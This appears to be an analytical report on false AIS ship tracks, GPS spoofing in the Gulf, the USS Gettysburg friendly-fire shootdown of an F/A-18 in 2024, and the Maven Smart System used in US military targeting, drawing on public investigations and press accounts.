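Fusion software can easily give an AIS report too much weight, because GPS is usually accurate to about 10 metres. That figure is right for a working receiver but doesn't account for forged positions. Suppose the software holds a radar track with a standard deviation of 300 metres and assumes 10 metres for the AIS report. The gain is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.01²) = 0.999, so the track moves almost all the way to the reported position. If the report falls outside the gate, the display shows a named ship where there is none and an unnamed contact where the ship really is.

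AIS can mislead a headquarters in three main ways:

| Cause | What the display shows | Where the ship is |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fabricates AIS messages | A named ship in a place it never visited | Anywhere, perhaps in port |
| False satellite signals mislead an honest ship | The ship in the wrong place | Usually within range of the interference |
| The crew switches AIS off | Nothing, or an old position | Anywhere it could have reached since |

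### Nearly a hundred naval vessels

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* gives the fullest account of the fabricated tracks. It is by Bjorn Bergman, an analyst for that organisation and for SkyTruth, which both monitor the sea with satellite data. Bergman first saw the method used harmlessly, when whoever ran some simulated sailing races fed the boats' invented positions into a public tracking site. The boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the antennas that had supposedly received their signals were ashore and had a range of about 60 miles at most.

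In February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS to be on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the Swedish Navy told a newspaper that the positions were false. At first they looked just like real ones. However, AIS messages contain data that a bridge display doesn't show, including information that transponders use to coordinate their broadcasts, and Bergman found a pattern specific to the false tracks. His article doesn't describe the pattern, presumably so that forgers can't remove it.

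A search for the same pattern found nearly 100 US and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of them with satellite images taken as the ships supposedly passed, and none showed the ship. Satellite images did show the same ships when they were sending normal messages.

On 18 September 2020, for example, AIS showed the US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen on its way to the Baltic. A satellite radar image shows nothing at that position, although the ship is 100 metres long and two much smaller trawlers are plainly visible nearby. The track entered the Baltic on 23 September. Four days later the ship sent an apparently genuine position from near the coast of Virginia, at least 3,500 nautical miles away. It would have had to average more than 36 knots to get there in that time. Another false track showed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth off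 Ireland with five other warships. A satellite photograph shows none of the six there, and news reports and other photographs placed them in various ports.

One of the more provocative tracks put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad. In all, 11 warships of NATO countries and their allies seemed to enter Russian or disputed waters, but two Russian warships also seemed to enter the waters of Ukraine and Poland. Nobody has shown who was responsible. Bergman thought the forger might have been testing the technique or trying to spread distrust.

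### HMS Defender and HNLMS Evertsen

The British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen docked at Odessa on 18 June 2021. Overnight, tracking sites showed them sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships still in Odessa, roughly 300 km away.

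USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* brought the case to wide attention. The blog Sealinka (2021), which reposted the article, reports that MarineTraffic, a public tracking site, got the positions from a receiving station at Chornomorsk, near Odessa. That station should not have been able to receive signals from a ship off Sevastopol, because the distance is several times the normal range of a shore antenna. The false Defender track also carried the identity number the ship was using at the time, so checking the number would have made the track more believable.

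Todd Humphreys, who studies satellite-navigation security at the University of Texas, thought it would be easy to invent an AIS signal for Defender and broadcast it around the Black Sea, according to the university's Radionavigation Laboratory. The forger may not have needed a transmitter. Only shore stations, not satellites, reported the suspect warship tracks, and a receiver at Gdynia in Poland supposedly picked up one position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. Both facts suggest that somebody fed simulated messages into the internet services that collect AIS data. However, other false positions came through receivers close enough to pick up a real broadcast, and Global Fishing Watch could not establish how the data got in.

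On 23 June Defender actually sailed past Crimea with its AIS on, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the waters Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots, which Britain denied. Bergman argued that the danger would have been greater if Defender's AIS had been off, because a false track could then have shown the ship closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. With AIS on, a forger could still have added a false track, but the records would have shown the ship in two places at once.

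There is no sign that the June tracks deceived a navy. Russian radar would have shown whether two warships were approaching Sevastopol, and the ships' commanders knew where they were. The tracks were more likely to deceive people who had only AIS, such as journalists or staff at a distant headquarters.

### Honest ships in the wrong place

In the Gulf, most false positions have come from real ships whose GPS receivers were spoofed. A spoofer transmits counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones, and the receiver locks on to them. A jammer only blocks the real signals, but firms that count incidents often call both "jamming". An experienced crew soon notices when its display shows the ship on land, and can steer by radar and landmarks. But the AIS transponder takes its position from the same receiver, so every other ship's display repeats the error, as Humphreys explains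 in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Many ships appear to sail in circles, which he suspects is the default setting of some cheap spoofing devices.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, GPS interference affected about 970 ships a day, according to *Middle East on the Precipice* by the tracking company Windward. A maritime information centre in France reported nearly 1,000 a day, according to the law firm Steptoe's overview, *GPS Jamming During Israel-Iran War Demonstrates Risks to Civilian Operations*. Later that month the number reached about 1,600, including small craft, and at the peak nearly a quarter of all vessels in the region were affected at least once in 24 hours, according to Windward figures in The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). JMIC's *Update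 009* (2025) traced interference in the Strait of Hormuz to the port of Bandar Abbas. Two tankers collided in the Gulf of Oman on the night of 17 June, and investigators considered jamming as a possible cause.

The interference returned when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, but the counts for that war are harder to reconcile. Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* reports more than 1,100 ships within 24 hours. Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* gives 283 for the first day and 559 for 7 March. Its total of 2,694 for the first eight days is probably the sum of the daily counts, which would count some ships more than once. Lloyd's List had found 655 different ships in the first few days. *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from Pole Star Global,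 another tracking company, reports only 231 suspicious ships out of 3,396 since 5 March. The companies used different areas and definitions, and they sell remedies for the problem. Several hundred ships a day is a reasonable estimate for early March, with perhaps over 1,000 on the worst day.

Humphreys was sure that Iran was responsible for the interference. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that Gulf states defending themselves against drones might also be contributing. By 9 April, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and localised, with a marked fall in the Gulf since mid-March. In November it still reported interference in the strait and noted an increase in the Gulf.

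### Ships that stop transmitting

A ship that isn't broadcasting on AIS leaves a gap that is easy to mistake for empty sea. Switching AIS off isn't proof of wrongdoing, since a fishing vessel can generally do so without penalty, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*.

The *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), published that August by the British reporting centre UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), used AIS alone to describe traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. It counted 39 full transits in a week, 27 by the northern route that Iran controls and 12 by the southern route along Oman. UKMTO inferred, perhaps correctly, that operators increasingly favoured the north, but some of the apparent move could be southern traffic that had disappeared from the data. Ships on the southern route had a strong reason to stop transmitting,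 because 14 of the 16 projectile strikes since 6 July had been there. UKMTO labelled the figures as AIS-derived and warned that its traffic map did not capture transits by ships that were not transmitting.

By November ships had a stronger incentive to turn AIS off, because JMIC reported that Iranian attacks and pressure fell particularly on ships with it on. For 22 to 25 November, US naval data recorded 128 US-assisted crossings, while commercial tracking showed three others, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). The two figures cover different categories of ship, so the gap does not measure how many were silent, but someone relying on the tracking figure alone would have known about little of the traffic. The US figures were also hard to check. Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'* reported UKMTO's caution that it could not independently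 verify all the movements.

### Why agreement can mislead

An invented ship that moves steadily at 15 knots fits a tracker's predictions better than a real ship that keeps changing course. The invented ship's reports agree because one program generated them all, but the tracker can still count each one as new evidence for the track.

Tracking websites can share a source, as ships on Link 16 do. When MarineTraffic showed Defender off Sevastopol, other tracking sites did too, so a headquarters that subscribed to several could have counted one false position several times.

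Suppose an analyst sees a warship's track on a website and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is false. A second website shows the same track. If both sites use the same feed, the second would show the track whether it was true or false, so the chance stays at 20%, however many such sites show it. An independent source, a satellite radar image, then shows empty sea at the reported position. If the radar misses a ship of that size 5% of the time, and wrongly shows one on empty sea 5% of the time, the chance that the track is false rises to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%.

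### Automated checks

The simplest automated check is for impossible motion. In March 2026, JMIC (2026) found several hundred merchant ships above 1,000 gross tons whose positions implied speeds of more than 30 knots. Pole Star Global recorded a tanker at 102 knots. A speed limit catches sudden jumps but not a fabricated voyage at normal speed, and JMIC gave no error rate for its check. Comparing a ship's track with its reported heading can catch more, because heading normally comes from a compass that GPS interference does not affect. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards Hormuz, and MarineTraffic found that the tracks did not fit their reported headings. Unusually regular motion can also be a sign of false positions. According to SeafoodSource's *Global Fishing Watch, SkyTruth warn of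 vessels falsifying coordinates*, Bergman noticed that a Russian tanker's false positions lacked the usual small changes of course and speed.

Radio direction finding can test where an AIS message came from. A receiver that measures bearing to within two degrees can place a transmitter 40 nautical miles away to within about 1.4 miles on either side of the bearing line. This would expose a ship whose AIS position was well off that line, whether its crew was lying or its GPS was wrong. The method can't locate the source of a message inserted through the internet, because there is no radio signal to measure, but if a receiver near the claimed position picked up nothing, that would be a useful clue.

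An identity history check compares a track with where the ship was before and afterwards. Many warships consistently use one identity number, and enthusiasts photograph them in port, so analysts can confirm which ship a number belongs to. This check exposed the Bruce C. Heezen's impossible Atlantic crossing. It is weaker when a forger starts the false voyage from the ship's real port, as happened with Defender.

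Satellite radar is the strongest of these checks because it does not depend on anything the ship transmits. The European Sentinel-1 satellites reliably detect ships over 50 metres long, even through cloud, and in 2021 they covered each part of Europe about every other day. Bergman later built a system that automatically matches Sentinel-1 detections with AIS, according to Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide*. Such comparisons can also expose crews that falsify their own positions. In early 2023 Global Fishing Watch found four tankers broadcasting elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away. In September 2026 a Chinese research vessel was holding station between Taiwan and the Philippines while its AIS signal showed it elsewhere, according to MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026). But a satellite may not pass for a day or more, and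 many of the suspect warship tracks had no matching image.

Bergman's 15 comparisons are the closest thing to a published error rate for finding false warship tracks. His search was right in all 15, which is an impressive result but from a small sample. A search with an 18% false-alarm rate would be right 15 times in a row about once in 20 attempts. Bergman could also check only tracks for which a suitable image existed, so the 15 were not a random sample. The comparisons also don't measure how many false tracks the search missed. It could miss tracks forged with different software, which might leave a different pattern or none.

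### The Common Operational Database

The US Navy has sought to use uncrewed craft to watch areas where it has too few ships. The Common Operational Database project, which began in mid-2023, was meant to let these craft share and analyse sensor data when communications are poor or blocked by an enemy. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, ran it with Project Overmatch, the Navy's programme for connecting its forces.

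Three companies received prototype agreements in January 2024. Ditto supplied software that synchronises data between craft, so each has a current picture when it reconnects. Syntiant provided AI models that run on the craft and that the Navy can retrain. HarperDB built the system that collects and distributes the data, which gives users both the raw data and a display. The companies demonstrated their work in government-run exercises, the last at Task Force 59, the Navy's unit for uncrewed systems in Bahrain.

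Defense Innovation Unit's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024) calls all three companies successful but gives no rates for missed ships, false detections or wrong matches. It also doesn't mention any check on AIS. The project could still help with false positions, because an uncrewed boat with a camera can go to a reported position to check it. Access to raw data would also help, if analysts have time to use it. But synchronisation would also send a false track to every craft that reconnects, unless the track was already marked as doubtful.

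## USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet seconds after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another jet. The cruiser targeted a third but did not fire. Its crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the region for more than a year. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who followed a mistaken report when their combat system had the right data, the sailors on watch on Gettysburg did not know that the systems that should have marked the jets as friendly were failing.

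Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of the 152-page report on 4 December 2025. Air Force Times, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quote many of its findings. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in Station HYPO. He relied on unnamed informants and wrote roughly ten months before the report's release, so his details need more caution than the investigators' findings.

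### The night in Zulu and local time

Published accounts disagree about when the cruiser fired, mostly because they use different time zones. Air Force Times uses Zulu time, the universal time that military units share, which is three hours behind local time in Yemen and Saudi Arabia.

| Zulu time, 21 December | Local time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | About 20:00 | Truman's aircraft launch for strikes on Yemen |
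| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | About 21:00 to just after midnight | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | Night of 21–22 December | The Houthis attack the strike group; jets switch from strike missions to air defence; aircraft begin to return |
| 23:25 | 02:25, 22 December | Gettysburg fires the first missile |
| 23:26 | 02:26 | Gettysburg fires the second missile |
| Almost 23:30 | Almost 02:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered the cruiser to stop |

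The converted time agrees with US Central Command's first statement, which put the shootdown in the early morning of 22 December (quoted by Fabey in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the Zulu date, 21 December. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) wrongly gives 11:25 p.m. Zulu as local time. TWZ's "shortly before 2 a.m." and Eyer's "around 0300" are each off by about half an hour.

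These were the strike group's first strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Commanders moved some strike jets to air defence. Captain Justin Hodges, Gettysburg's commanding officer, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

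The change made it harder to know which aircraft were still out. Members of the watch team in the cruiser's combat information center (CIC) already did not understand the timing of the strikes or how the aircraft would return, according to investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, although it was responsible for the group's air defence.

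The jet that Gettysburg shot down had been refuelling other aircraft, including the second jet the ship fired at. Its crew saw the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. A minute later, the second jet's crew saw another missile turn towards them and accelerated away with afterburners. They estimated that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this fits The Aviationist's figure of 100 feet.

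### Five weakened sources of identity

Gettysburg had several ways of recognising a friendly aircraft, and all of them were working badly or had recently done so.

The most important system here was the cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Several watchstanders told investigators that it failed often and in different ways. Sometimes the display showed stale replies, so an operator could not tell whether an aircraft was still answering, and sometimes it did not show replies in Mode 5, an encrypted mode. The system also produced what the investigators called "spiral tracks", presumably false tracks that curled away from an aircraft's real path. Defense-Aerospace cites an unnamed account of the report that put the failures of the ship's identification systems at an average of 11 a day, or about one every two hours. If that is right, what a sailor heard about the system at the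 start of a watch could easily have been out of date before the watch ended.

The investigators also recorded a separate fault, in which IFF replies were "not correlating" with the shared radar tracks of the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). An aircraft could therefore reply correctly, and the ship could receive the reply, without the software attaching it to the aircraft's track. Eyer reports that CEC was not working that night and that the ship had not reported the failure. A working CEC would have given the ship a better track, but the correlation fault shows that the track could still have lacked an identity. Eyer's argument that a working CEC would have removed any chance of the shootdown is therefore too strong.

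Link 16 should have provided another check, because the jets identify themselves over it. The three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the first missile, so it can't by itself explain why the jets lacked a friendly label. But investigators found that the link had been noticeably degraded for weeks and had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. Eyer gives two further explanations, that the jet reportedly was not transmitting on Link 16 and that the cruiser's software was delaying the position messages it received. The investigators listed a problem with these messages among the ship's own deficiencies, which favours the second explanation, though both could be true.

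The cruiser's radar coverage was also reduced because Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, and a cruiser shuts down much of its main radar during landings to avoid harming the helicopter. Full coverage returned only shortly before the ship fired. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that watches the airspace around a carrier, could have filled the gap, but its radar had a fault.

Some of the five system failures that night may have had a common cause, since five unrelated systems would be unlikely to fail together. Eyer writes that IFF replies, Link 16 position messages and electronic warfare reports all passed through one part of Aegis, the command and decision subsystem, and could get stuck there. He says the Navy had rushed the subsystem's software and delivered it with known faults that it did not disclose to the ship. The Navy has not publicly confirmed this account, although officials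 did acknowledge faults in Aegis software and in how IFF worked with other systems.

If Eyer is right, the crew had less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of sensors. He explains that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before it fires and blocks the shot if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. A fault that stopped the display from showing a reply could also have stopped this last technical safeguard from receiving it.

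### How the jets became missiles

The error took at least two steps, one in the software and one in the crew's reasoning.

Eyer reports that an operator aboard Gettysburg got a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage so the helicopter could land, lost the jet, and detected it again after the landing. If the tracker then gave the jet a new track without the old label, this would explain why an already identified aircraft reappeared as unidentified. The CIC watch was also changing at about this time, so the operator who had seen the reply may have left the console. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

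The ship's displays labelled the returning jets "unknown", which accurately described what the software had established. The crew then decided that the jets were missiles. Air Force Times reports that observers aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. On that belief, an unknown contact heading for the carrier had to be something else. It also reports that some radio calls during the return had gone unacknowledged. The cruiser had been fighting off missiles and drones shortly before, and there was some confusion about whether the attack was over, according to a Business Insider report that Ubiratã Online reposted.

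The rules made it easier to reach this conclusion. According to Eyer, ships in a group under air attack must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The jets therefore had to be identified as friendly, which was possible only through equipment that was failing. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had faced much the same requirement.

The crew had other evidence that the aircraft were friendly. The Washington Times quotes the report as citing "multiple data points" that should have shown this, though the published accounts don't list them. Eyer describes one. An operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message apparently got stuck in the software. He could have said it aloud, but crews had grown used to passing such information through the combat system. This works well unless the system fails to deliver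 a message and doesn't show that it has failed.

The jets' height and speed might also have helped the crew tell them from missiles. A landing jet and an anti-ship missile both head for the carrier, but a jet usually descends from much higher and slows down as it approaches. None of the published accounts of the investigation gives the height and speed shown on Gettysburg's displays, so it isn't possible to judge how much the tracks resembled missiles.

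### One strike group, two pictures

The officers on Truman saw a different picture from the cruiser's. At 23:25 Zulu the strike group's staff lawyer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly aircraft, where the cruiser had reported an anti-ship missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the cruiser might be firing on friendly aircraft, for which the Navy has the code word "Bittersweet". But for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who represents the admiral on watch, did not order the cruiser to hold fire, cease fire or break off.

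The second missile left the ship about a minute after the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented that launch. Still, five minutes is a long time for a commander to leave a third shot possible. Investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet.

TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. Eyer writes that at least one woman aboard the carrier said on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but was not persistent or forceful enough.

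Under the strike group's system of command by veto, which Eyer calls command by negation, the cruiser could fire unless the admiral's staff objected. This saves time when everybody sees the same threat. But when the staff see a friendly aircraft where the cruiser sees a threat, their silence has the same effect as approval. To stop the shot, somebody must notice the disagreement, be confident enough to act on it, and reach the cruiser over crowded radio circuits within seconds.

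As the air-defence commander, Gettysburg decided what to shoot, but people aboard the carrier had better information about these particular aircraft. The unit leading air defence can easily seem the most reliable source on what is in the air, so a staff officer whose display disagrees with the cruiser's may assume that the cruiser's crew has more information.

When two displays show different identities for the same aircraft, at least one is nearly always wrong or out of date. Software could check for such conflicts. If the carrier's system held a track as friendly while the cruiser's was preparing to engage the same object, both could show an alert. The check would need a working link between the ships, which this group often lacked, and it would fail if bad correlation gave the object two tracks. Still, the staff lawyer found the discrepancy by eye, so the information needed for an alert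 was probably available.

### The captain, the training and the equipment

Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. They concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

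These findings are compatible, but they rely on a generous meaning of "available". Information in the ship or on a display aboard the carrier was available to the captain in principle, but it helped him little if the operator who had it pressed a button that did not work, or if the lawyer who saw it could not get through. The case against him is stronger for the second shot, because by then someone may have called out that the ship was firing on friendly aircraft. But he had only about a minute, and the published accounts don't show whether he heard the call.

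He also had reason to fear waiting, since a captain who held fire against every unknown contact might eventually have lost a ship. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and the strike group had shot down real cruise missiles that night.

The Navy attributed the error to too little integrated training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake.

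Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea on the deployment apart. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Sailors who barely know each other are presumably less likely to interrupt one another on a radio circuit, especially to contradict a cruiser's commanding officer.

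The press release does not mention equipment, and The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF and radar faults. In a briefing, however, a Navy official told reporters that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems was "across the board", not limited to cruisers. More than 30 warships had been in sustained combat in the region, and the Navy had found several faults in Aegis software that put crews at risk. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified significant degradation in Gettysburg's core interoperability system, including in tracking and identification. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, she was the first ship of her class to complete a modernisation that upgraded her air-defence systems.

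Neither a careless crew nor a broken system alone explains the shootdown. If IFF and Link 16 had worked, the jets would almost certainly have appeared as friendly, and the crew's weak teamwork would not have mattered that night. But other ships had the same IFF fault in the same conflict without shooting down a US jet, which suggests that training, planning and luck also mattered. The investigation can't show how much, because Gettysburg differed from those ships in many ways.

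Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, took some of the responsibility, writing that as fleet commander he had not effectively assessed the total risk from the strike group's equipment and proficiency. This seems to be the fairest description of the failure by the commands above the ship. People knew about the degraded link, the IFF faults and the shortened training separately, but nobody considered them together and concluded that the cruiser should be slower to trust its own displays.

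Hodges's departure was more likely an ordinary change of command than a dismissal, whatever action the Navy took later. Air Force Times and TWZ report that he was relieved about a month after the shootdown, but a Navy officer who takes command routinely "relieves" the previous captain. The Washington Times adds that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him for cause. Eyer states that he was not fired. The press release attributes the removal of Truman's captain after a later collision to a loss of confidence, but contains no such statement about Hodges. A senior official said that the Navy had disciplined all the operators involved, with measures ranging from withdrawing watch qualifications to procedures under military law, but refused to publish the results.

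### Trusting the health of the picture

Investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised sailors throughout the chain of command for trusting information from the ship's technology too much.

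Most laboratory experiments measure over-reliance on software recommendations, but no software had recommended that Gettysburg's crew fire at a missile. The crew assumed that the picture's sources were working, so when no friendly reply appeared beside a track, they concluded that the aircraft had not sent one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy missile never sends a valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. The display misses the reply from 2% of friendly aircraft when IFF is working properly and from half of them when it is degraded. The chance that a contact without a reply is friendly then depends on the state of the equipment and on how many of the incoming contacts are the group's own jets.

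| Share of incoming contacts that are friendly | IFF healthy | IFF degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, because many jets are still returning | 15% | 82% |
| 10%, because nearly all have landed | 0.2% | 5% |

In the top row, a contact with no IFF identity on the screen is probably a missile if IFF is working and probably a friend if it is not. Link 16 can further mislead a crew that wrongly assumes IFF is working. If the crew treats a missing Link 16 identity as separate, equally reliable evidence, the estimated chance that the contact is friendly falls from 15% to less than 0.4%. If a single software fault is blocking both identities, the missing Link 16 identity adds no information and the true chance is still 82%.

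The incident supports displaying the health of sensors and links. Many of Gettysburg's sailors knew that IFF failed often, but those on watch did not know it was failing at the time. The faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command, and the change of watch made that information easier to lose. A warning on the display would have remained visible after the watch changed.

Checking IFF against aircraft the ship has already identified would be a better test than an ordinary status light, which might show only that the equipment has power, even when the system is displaying stale replies. If ten friendly jets are reporting their positions over Link 16 and only four appear to answer IFF, something is wrong with IFF, and the display could show "4 of 10" beside any track that lacks a reply. This test fails if Link 16 is also down, but the ship can still query its own helicopter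 or ask the carrier by voice how many aircraft are answering.

But an alarm that sounded at every failure would go off 11 times a day, and crews would soon learn to dismiss it. The warning would probably work better if it appeared when an operator selected an unidentified track, and again when someone prepared to fire at it. The crew could then have a standing rule that a missing reply doesn't count as evidence of an enemy while IFF is degraded, and that somebody must check with the carrier by voice if there is time.

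Even this might not have saved the jets. Gettysburg's crew believed the friendly aircraft had landed, so the bottom row of the table applies. If they had known IFF was degraded, they would still have thought the contact 95% likely to be a missile. They also needed a reliable count of the aircraft still in the air, which the carrier could have supplied.

### What the Navy has changed

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than 55 million dollars correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. Officials said they had worked aggressively to identify and fix the IFF fault across the fleet, but were still working to clear the backlog of software problems. They gave no failure rates from before and after the corrections, so it is hard to tell how much more reliable identification has become.

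The Navy's surface warfare training organisation introduced 15 initiatives. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for making sure that lessons from mishaps reach future training, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. Sharing the report takes little effort and could matter a good deal, since the Patriot units in Kuwait had never heard about the false tracks that another battery saw in Jordan.

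More training together should make it easier for a staff officer to interrupt a cruiser's crew. But the Navy still had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea when it released the report, and the official who gave that figure defended sending strike groups into demanding situations. Eyer claims that Gettysburg performed poorly in training before deployment and that the Navy certified her anyway because it had too few cruisers to hold one back. If he is right, new courses will help only if the Navy is willing to keep home any ship whose crew fails them.

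In their published descriptions of the fixes, officials mention repaired software and better-trained sailors, but no display that would warn a crew when IFF or Link 16 is failing. Repairs make such failures rarer, so crews will have even less reason to suspect one when it happens.

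## Maven Smart System and the US Navy's maritime operations centres

US headquarters increasingly plan strikes in Maven Smart System, a shared map and planning tool that the data company Palantir builds for the Department of Defense. A headquarters can plan a strike on a fixed site days ahead, while a warship's crew may have only minutes to decide about a track. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

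The fullest public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so it is better evidence of what the software does than of how well it works.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters in March 2025. A year later the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget.

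### From a yellow box to a strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a coastal road. Going by the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a headquarters would handle it in Maven roughly as follows:

1. Detection. An image-recognition model finds the launcher in the video and puts a labelled yellow box around it.
2. Validation. An analyst looks at the picture and accepts or corrects the label.
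3. Target record. A user selects the launcher as a target, and the software keeps its location and the supporting intelligence together.
4. Options. The software lists the aircraft, ships or batteries that could hit it, and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. Order. The user picks one and sends the order from the same screen.
6. Assessment. The user watches the drone or satellite feed to see what the strike did.

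Most of this is automated analysis, which Aegis also does over a smaller area. The ranking in step 4 also automates part of the choice between actions. It falls somewhere between levels 3 and 5 on the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 3 the computer narrows the choice to a few options, and at level 5 it acts once the person approves.

A building already in a military database can enter this sequence at step 3, so no camera has to detect it and no analyst has to check a new label.

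### Three kinds of software behind one map

People often discuss Maven as a single AI, but its main functions fail in different ways.

| Function | What it does | Typical error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Labels objects in pictures and video | A lorry labelled as a launcher | A second look at the picture |
| Data integration | Puts many sources on one map | An old record displayed like a new one | The record's date and origin |
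| Language model | Answers questions, condenses documents, suggests plans | A fluent summary with a fact missing or invented | The original document |

Data integration probably matters most to a naval headquarters, though it gets the least attention. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Before that, analysts carried information between separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a related product, combines satellite data, radar data, social media posts and ships' Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that it can alert users when conditions they set are met. If a user set an alert for a warship coming within five miles of a coast, a fabricated AIS track would trigger it as easily as a real ship.

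The language model, a later addition, lets an analyst type a question about the battlefield, search uploaded documents, or look for patterns in thousands of image detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from image recognition. No published measurement supports either figure, but if the two multiply, a job that once took 50 minutes would now take one.

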